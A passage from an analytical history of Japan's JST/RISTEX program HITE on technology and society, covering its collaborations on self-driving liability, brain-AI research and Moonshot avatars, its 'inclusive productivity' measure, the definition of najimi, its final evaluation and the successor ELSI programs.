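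The main meeting took place at JST on 19 November 2018, jointly with a Nagoya University team from another JST program. About 80 people came, including JST's president. Shiroyama explained the meeting's purpose, Inatani presented the proposed changes to criminal law, and Matsuura raised doubts about dividing responsibility among several parties. Yoshiki Ninomiya, a director of the self-driving company Tier IV, spoke with the lawyer Yuka Nakagawa about the state of the technology and its legal problems. Hidenao Kawai, who headed an institute working on standards for automated driving, described the safety rules being prepared for levels 2 and 3.

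The meeting brought HITE's long-term proposals to people who were writing rules and building cars, an audience that a philosopher or psychologist working alone would have struggled to reach. But the printed program lists nobody speaking for accident victims or other road users, although HITE required its own projects to involve the people affected. Yoshida is not listed either, so there was no speaker on the psychology of sharing control with a machine.

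The managers learned more about government policy and how their proposals might be received, but they had not yet brought about a policy change. Kokuryo returned to the subject in JST's booklet *HITE book vol5*. He wrote that blaming individuals or companies gives nobody enough reason to make the whole system safer. Self-driving cars could help old people who can no longer drive, but only if someone soon settled who was responsible for the cars. Kokuryo thought the question had passed the research stage and it was time for HITE to put its work since 2016 to use.

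An earlier pairing, between Akihiko Konagaya's group and Ryuma Shineha's team, was simpler and met a clearer need. Konagaya led engineers developing molecular robots, tiny machines built from biological molecules. He worried that someone might turn the robots into weapons or that they might be unsafe inside the body. At a conference in the United States he had seen researchers studying such issues alongside the engineering, but he could find nobody in Japan to do the same. Members of Shineha's team had studied the social effects of genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, but knew few people in information technology.

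Both teams received planning studies in 2016, and the managers introduced them to each other. Shineha's team then chose molecular robots as a test case for real-time technology assessment, which means studying a technology's likely social effects while engineers are still developing it. The board funded both as full projects the following year. The planning studies worked as RISTEX intended, because each team found the expertise it lacked before the larger grant began.

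### The 2018 survey

RISTEX commissioned an outside body, the Institute for Future Engineering, to survey the board and the projects in May and June 2018. All 11 advisers then serving replied, as did 49 of the 57 project members it asked. In the institute's report, 38 of the 49 members said that HITE's activities had influenced how they ran their projects.

That figure is encouraging but easy to overstate. Of the 38, 27 chose the milder answer, that HITE had influenced them to some extent, and that influence was not necessarily an improvement. HITE's staff had also drawn up the list of people to ask, largely from project leaders, retreat attendees and subscribers to the program's mailing list, so members who had little to do with HITE were less likely to be on it. Even within this group, project leaders were more likely to report some influence (10 of 11) than ordinary members (16 of 22).

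When members picked the activities that had influenced them most, the retreats came first with 21 mentions and contact with assigned advisers came second with 12. Some still found the retreats wasteful. One suggested replacing the long series of project talks with posters to leave time for working together, and another complained about formal greetings and small talk.

A more basic complaint was that HITE did not give credit for scholarly research. One member was shocked to hear this and returned to it in several answers. A project leader asked how the managers could judge progress toward a social goal without properly counting the papers and reports produced along the way. Kokuryo had told every leader that papers were not the final goal, which is reasonable for a program meant to change policy. But young researchers need publications to get their next job, and the managers should have made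 clear how much papers would count.

Despite Kokuryo's warning to applicants in 2016, one member wrote that HITE felt like an ordinary grant. According to this member, the managers encouraged projects to work together but did not know whom each project was meant to benefit and showed no wish to change themselves.

The advisers also criticized their own role. Three of the 11 said they had too little contact with their projects. Some thought that advisers with other jobs were limited in what they could do, and one suggested appointing full-time advisers. Others said that advisers assigned to projects seldom talked to each other, and that it was hard to tell early what a project would contribute to HITE as a whole. One wanted better material for judging the program's overall progress. Another thought the board should have done more to encourage each team's existing strengths.

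The complaint about contact is understandable given the advisers' workload. If they shared the projects evenly, each adviser had two or three at the time of the survey, and three to five after the board added seven more projects that autumn. Several advisers also thought the program had too little time and money for its task.

In the mid-term report that December, the managers acknowledged the advisers' criticisms and said the system might need rethinking. Five years later, the passage on assigned advisers in the closing report repeats the praise from 2018 but leaves out the criticisms.

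## Work with other research programs and the final evaluation, 2020 to 2024

HITE held its last call for projects in 2019. From 2020, its managers took up new subjects mainly by working with other research programs. They described this as using the co-evolution platform they had spent several years building. The two largest collaborations were with JST-funded engineers, one on connecting brains to AI and the other on remotely operated avatars.

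The managers also held eight public online seminars with Academyhills, an adult-education business run by the property developer Mori Building. Many of its members worked in industry, which RISTEX had found hard to reach. Kokuryo spoke at one on personal data in October 2021.

### The Ikegaya project on brains and AI

The neuroscientist Yuji Ikegaya's project began in 2018 under ERATO, a JST scheme for large basic research projects. Ikegaya wanted to find out how far AI could extend what a brain can do. His team planned to implant chips in rats' brains to give them information they cannot normally sense, and to see how their behavior changed. It also planned to decode hidden information in the brain and feed it back, to connect brains to the internet for tasks such as web searches, and to share information between brains.

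When JST chose the project, its reviewers said it needed thorough work on ELSI. JST then added an ELSI specialist to the committee monitoring the project, and committee members who visited the team warned it to present its results carefully. In July 2019 the JST department in charge of ERATO asked RISTEX how to proceed. According to Kokuryo's closing report, HITE was the only RISTEX program then dealing with ELSI.

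HITE's board worried that if HITE helped, people might think ELSI had become HITE's responsibility and no longer Ikegaya's. The board also worried that people might see the collaboration as a way of shielding the scientists from public criticism.

The managers responded by writing guidelines, which both sides accepted before work began. The two teams would remain independent and split the costs equally. Ikegaya's researchers would learn to think about the social consequences of their own work, so they could not just leave the subject to HITE. In the first phase the teams would only get to know each other's work. HITE and Ikegaya's team would then decide whether to go on to a full study.

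These rules dealt with the first worry better than the second. HITE had some protection because it could withdraw after the first phase. But the guidelines also listed raising social acceptance of the technology among the purposes of the collaboration. An independent study has to be free to conclude that the public is right to object, and that is harder if it is also meant to increase acceptance.

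The pandemic delayed the start until December 2020. Over four meetings, Ikegaya's team explained its research, HITE explained the history of ELSI, and Ryuma Shineha led a discussion of the unease between researchers and society. In April 2021 HITE proposed going ahead with the second phase, which ran from July 2021 to March 2023. It included nine regular meetings and seven study sessions, and involved three HITE teams, for ELSI, philosophy and the media.

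The managers thought much of the unease came from a gap between what the public hoped or feared and what the laboratory was doing. To study this gap, the teams surveyed 2,000 members of the public and 108 researchers about how they pictured brain-AI technology, and JST announced the results in December 2022. The teams also held two online workshops with citizens. They used the survey and workshops to map the different ways people framed the subject, but kept the map for their own use.

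The two sides published a joint statement on the problems the technology might cause and the arguments against it. Researchers at Osaka University wrote five background papers, including one on manipulation and one on "neurorights", proposed rights over one's own brain and mental life. A booklet and video showed the scientists' own doubts, because the managers had learned that one-way publicity does not soften opposition. The teams publicized the collaboration through Ikegaya's website rather than HITE's, to make clear that the ELSI work belonged to his project.

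Afterwards Ikegaya's team said that talking to humanities scholars had helped it see its research from a new angle, and that the work had earned some public trust. HITE's managers were pleased that their platform had worked with an outside partner and that young members of the laboratory had taken part. In the closing report, however, neither side mentions an experiment that the scientists changed as a result. HITE existed to feed social concerns back into technology, so such a change would have been the best evidence that the collaboration worked.

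### The Moonshot program and a new measure of productivity

HITE worked with three projects in the Japanese government's Moonshot program, led by Hiroshi Ishiguro, Ryota Kanai and Kouta Minamizawa. Moonshot funds ambitious research toward ten goals, and these projects come under the first, which is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. JST manages the research on this goal, which is about "cybernetic avatars", such as robots that people operate from a distance. Somebody who cannot leave home might use one to serve customers in a shop.

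The collaboration began slowly. HITE's team, made up entirely of its own managers and advisers, mapped the problems of an aging population and matched them with technologies, but then could not find a next step. Norihiro Hagita, the director of the Moonshot goal, said at a meeting that he wanted to think about what wealth is. His remark led HITE to the subject of productivity.

The government hoped avatars would raise productivity and so make up for Japan's shrinking workforce. The engineers were more interested in helping a wider range of people take part in society. Kokuryo discussed this conflict with Hagita, Minamizawa and others on a panel in August 2021. Labor productivity is output divided by labor input, so the easiest way to raise it is to employ only the most efficient people. Employing disabled or elderly people who want to work but produce less than average would lower it.

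That November, Kokuryo sat on a second panel, which discussed how to include well-being in the measure. The panelists found it hard to put a number on feeling secure or having contact with other people. HITE's team then struggled to agree on what to do next and spent part of late 2022 visiting the three projects. The managers had expected this stage to take about a year, but it took two.

At a workshop in August 2023, HITE proposed to stop trying to combine money and well-being in one figure. It would assess well-being separately and change only the economic measure, by dividing national output by the total population instead of by labor input. HITE called the result "inclusive productivity" and split it into two parts:

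output ÷ population = (output ÷ workers) × (workers ÷ population)

Avatars could raise the first part by helping each worker produce more, and the second by enabling more people to work.

An invented example shows the difference. In a society of 100 people, 50 work and make 10 units each. Another 10 then find work through avatars and make 4 units each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 60 |
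| Total output | 500 | 540 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 9 |
| Output per person | 5 | 5.4 |

The newcomers have made the society less productive by the usual measure but more productive by HITE's. The result by HITE's measure fits the fact that there is more to share.

HITE's figure is essentially national output per head, a measure economists have long used, but using it to judge a technology program is new. It does not show who receives the extra 40 units, how many hours people work or whether they wanted the jobs. It also excludes unpaid work, so if the 10 newcomers had been looking after relatives, the figure would rise even if nobody replaced the care. The figure does not change employers' incentives either, since a company that judges its managers by output per worker would still have a reason to turn the newcomers away.

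At the workshop, members of the three projects met with HITE's advisers, and the arguments were often fierce. HITE's managers thought the measure had given them a common subject to argue about. The managers said the Moonshot researchers had taken a first step toward communicating with the government and the public. That is a modest result for two years' work, but the description is probably accurate.

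### The 2023 definition of *najimi*

As HITE drew to a close, its managers defined *najimi*, a term researchers had complained was too vague. About a third of the projects that had filed their final reports described it as a balance that people have to keep adjusting. Several advisers agreed, including one who said *najimi* had turned out to be rather precarious and another who compared it to something that rattles at times but keeps running.

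In 2023 the managers adopted a definition of *najimi* with two conditions. Technical development and efforts to improve society and well-being must advance naturally together, and people must be able to resolve any conflict between the technology and the society they want, or at least have what they need to do so.

This definition is more useful than the earlier keywords, because an evaluator can use it to look for a conflict and ask whether people can deal with it. In the Moonshot work, that conflict was between productivity and inclusion. But the definition does not specify whose idea of a good society counts when people disagree. Its last condition is also easy to meet, since the people running a program can say they have supplied the means of resolving a conflict while the conflict continues.

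At a meeting to sum up the program, the board noted that *najimi* resembled AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The managers saw alignment as a technical problem for AI designers, but thought it was closely related to *najimi* and needed more discussion.

The main difference is that alignment fits the system to human aims, while *najimi* also requires people and their institutions to change. *Najimi* is therefore better suited to problems that no designer can solve alone, such as who pays when a well-designed car causes an accident. But it also carries a greater risk of mistaking resignation for adaptation. If residents of a nursing home dislike being watched by cameras and stop minding after a year, they may simply have given up. To tell the difference, someone has to ask what the residents wanted before the cameras arrived, which is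 the kind of question alignment starts from.

### The final evaluation

The managers also had to say what had become of the co-evolution platform, and they concluded that HITE itself was the platform. They listed six things it could do, including anticipating issues, building a shared vocabulary and working with outside partners to find solutions. Although some projects had tried to build software platforms and given up, the managers judged that HITE had broadly met its goal.

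They supported their case with a survey of the projects in October and November 2023. Of the 24 projects, 16 replied. Eleven said their research would not have happened without HITE, 13 said HITE had widened their network of researchers, and eight said it had sped up their research.

These answers call for some caution because eight projects did not reply, and those that did were judging a program that had paid for their work. At least three projects must have said both that HITE had sped up their research and that the research would not have existed without it, which is hard to reconcile. The survey suggests that HITE funded work that other funders would not have supported. It is weaker evidence for the platform, although the answers about networks are directly relevant.

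An eight-member RISTEX committee, chaired by Takayuki Hayashi of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, carried out the final evaluation. It read the closing report, questioned Kokuryo in January 2024 and issued its findings on 15 April. None of its members had a stake in HITE.

In its evaluation report, the committee praised the managers for adapting their calls for proposals and for turning a workshop with British researchers into a joint call. It admired the booklets, and thought the ERATO and Moonshot teams had turned to HITE because it offered something other programs did not. It was particularly impressed by how much the supervisor and advisers had done themselves, and suggested that RISTEX give future management teams a budget for such work. It had found *najimi* too abstract at the mid-term evaluation, but now thought the managers had made a convincing effort to give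 it substance.

The committee was less satisfied with the goal. It wrote that the goal had not been concrete enough to discuss whether HITE had built the platform or, if not, why. The committee thought the projects had shown that parts of a prototype could work. It could not tell from the closing report how the managers rated the projects' overall results or where they thought the program had fallen short.

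The committee's doubt is justified. If HITE was the platform, HITE built it just by operating, and no result could have shown otherwise. The answer also conflicts with the platform's purpose, which was to let this work continue, because HITE had a closing date. The managers have a better defense in the 2018 mid-term report, in which they promised only a prototype. The collaborations with Ikegaya and the Moonshot researchers are reasonable evidence of a prototype.

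Nobody had secured a way to keep the platform going. Partners had shared some of the collaborations' costs, but the platform could not support itself. The managers considered setting up an independent association and decided that it would need a strong, steady sponsor. They thought it more realistic to share contacts and methods with the ELSI centers that some universities were opening, and to have RISTEX fund similar programs. They argued that international talks on AI need researchers who stay with the subject, because government officials change posts often. Many of these researchers, they said, were working as volunteers. The committee supported further funding and wanted RISTEX to serve as a permanent base.

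### The gap on generative AI

No HITE project was chosen specifically to study generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In December 2018 the managers wrote that the AI boom was past its peak and that extreme claims, such as AI attacking humans, were disappearing from the media. They expected a calmer period of practical use. HITE made its last call for proposals in 2019. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of the projects had finished or were close to finishing.

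The managers were partly right, since practical use did spread. They were wrong about the boom, and this error matters more for HITE than for most programs, because HITE's purpose was to notice problems while a technology was still developing. The committee excused them, saying that nobody before 2022 could have foreseen the rapid spread of generative AI. That is somewhat generous, because in the closing report the managers themselves trace the technology to language models and image generators that appeared from 2018 to 2020, when HITE was still choosing projects or had only just stopped.

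The larger fault was in how RISTEX had set up the program. Even if the managers had seen the change coming in 2021, they would have had no further call for proposals to fund a new team. The committee drew a similar lesson and asked RISTEX to let future programs reorganize or extend their work when technology changes. It also thought HITE could have said more about generative AI in its last year or so.

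Individual researchers did respond. Arisa Ema, who had led one of the first HITE projects, joined the government's AI Strategy Council in May 2023. The Japanese science fiction writers' club, whose president Hirotaka Osawa had also led a project, published recommendations on generative AI. HITE had helped support people who could work on the new problem but had no organized way to bring them together on it.

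### What RISTEX funded next

In 2020, while HITE was still running, RISTEX started a broader ELSI program called RInCA (Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility). The social psychologist Kaori Karasawa supervises it, and it covers new technologies in general, from flying cars to stem cells. The evaluation committee called it a successor to HITE.

Several people from HITE went on to work in that program. According to RISTEX's October 2025 brochure, Tatsuhiko Inatani is leading a study of robots that form close relationships with people, due to run until March 2027. Ryuma Shineha led a study of how to assess emerging technologies, which ended in March 2024. The program's advisers include Hiroshi Nakagawa, who led one of HITE's joint projects with the UK, and Yuko Harayama, who chaired the Japanese side of the board that chose those projects.

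RInCA's 2025 call, JST's *2025年度（令和7年度）公募要領 科学技術の倫理的・法制度的・社会的課題（ELSI）への包括的実践研究開発プログラム* (2025), lists generative AI among its example subjects. JST expected to choose about two projects, each with an upper limit of roughly 6 to 12 million yen a year. Neither of the two it chose is mainly about generative AI. One is on neurotechnology, the subject of HITE's earlier work with Ikegaya, and the other is on viral infections.

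A second RISTEX program, which began in 2023, studies trust in digital information. Its 2025 projects include work on fair elections, local government and elderly people with cognitive difficulties. Some of its grants are for solving a known problem. Others are for working out what the problem is, which is close to HITE's approach.

According to JST's *社会技術研究開発事業 2025年度（令和7年度）公募要領 ＜共通事項＞* (2025), RISTEX invited proposals that year for its ELSI and digital trust programs and two others. In 2026 it invited proposals only for the other two, on local social problems and on care, according to JST's *社会技術研究開発事業 2026年度（令和8年度）公募要領 ＜共通事項＞* (2026). Existing projects on ELSI and digital trust can continue, some until March 2029.

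Some of HITE's subject has moved to JST's basic research schemes. In slides from April 2026, Naomi Yamashita of Kyoto University introduced a JST program on how people and AI can live and work together. The program is open to the humanities and social sciences and aims to catch early signs of problems AI may cause. CREST, a scheme that HITE's managers had once hoped would include ELSI reviews, has a program on the same theme. JST's *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業 2026年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (2026) announced plans for joint proposals with French researchers.

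These programs continue HITE's interest in how people and AI adapt to each other, but with different priorities. Yamashita's program mainly develops AI and the technologies behind it and uses social research to support that work, whereas HITE rejected proposals that aimed only to develop AI. In the closing report, HITE's managers welcomed the growing number of ELSI teams inside large technology programs but argued that Japan also needed a separate program that did not belong to the engineers.
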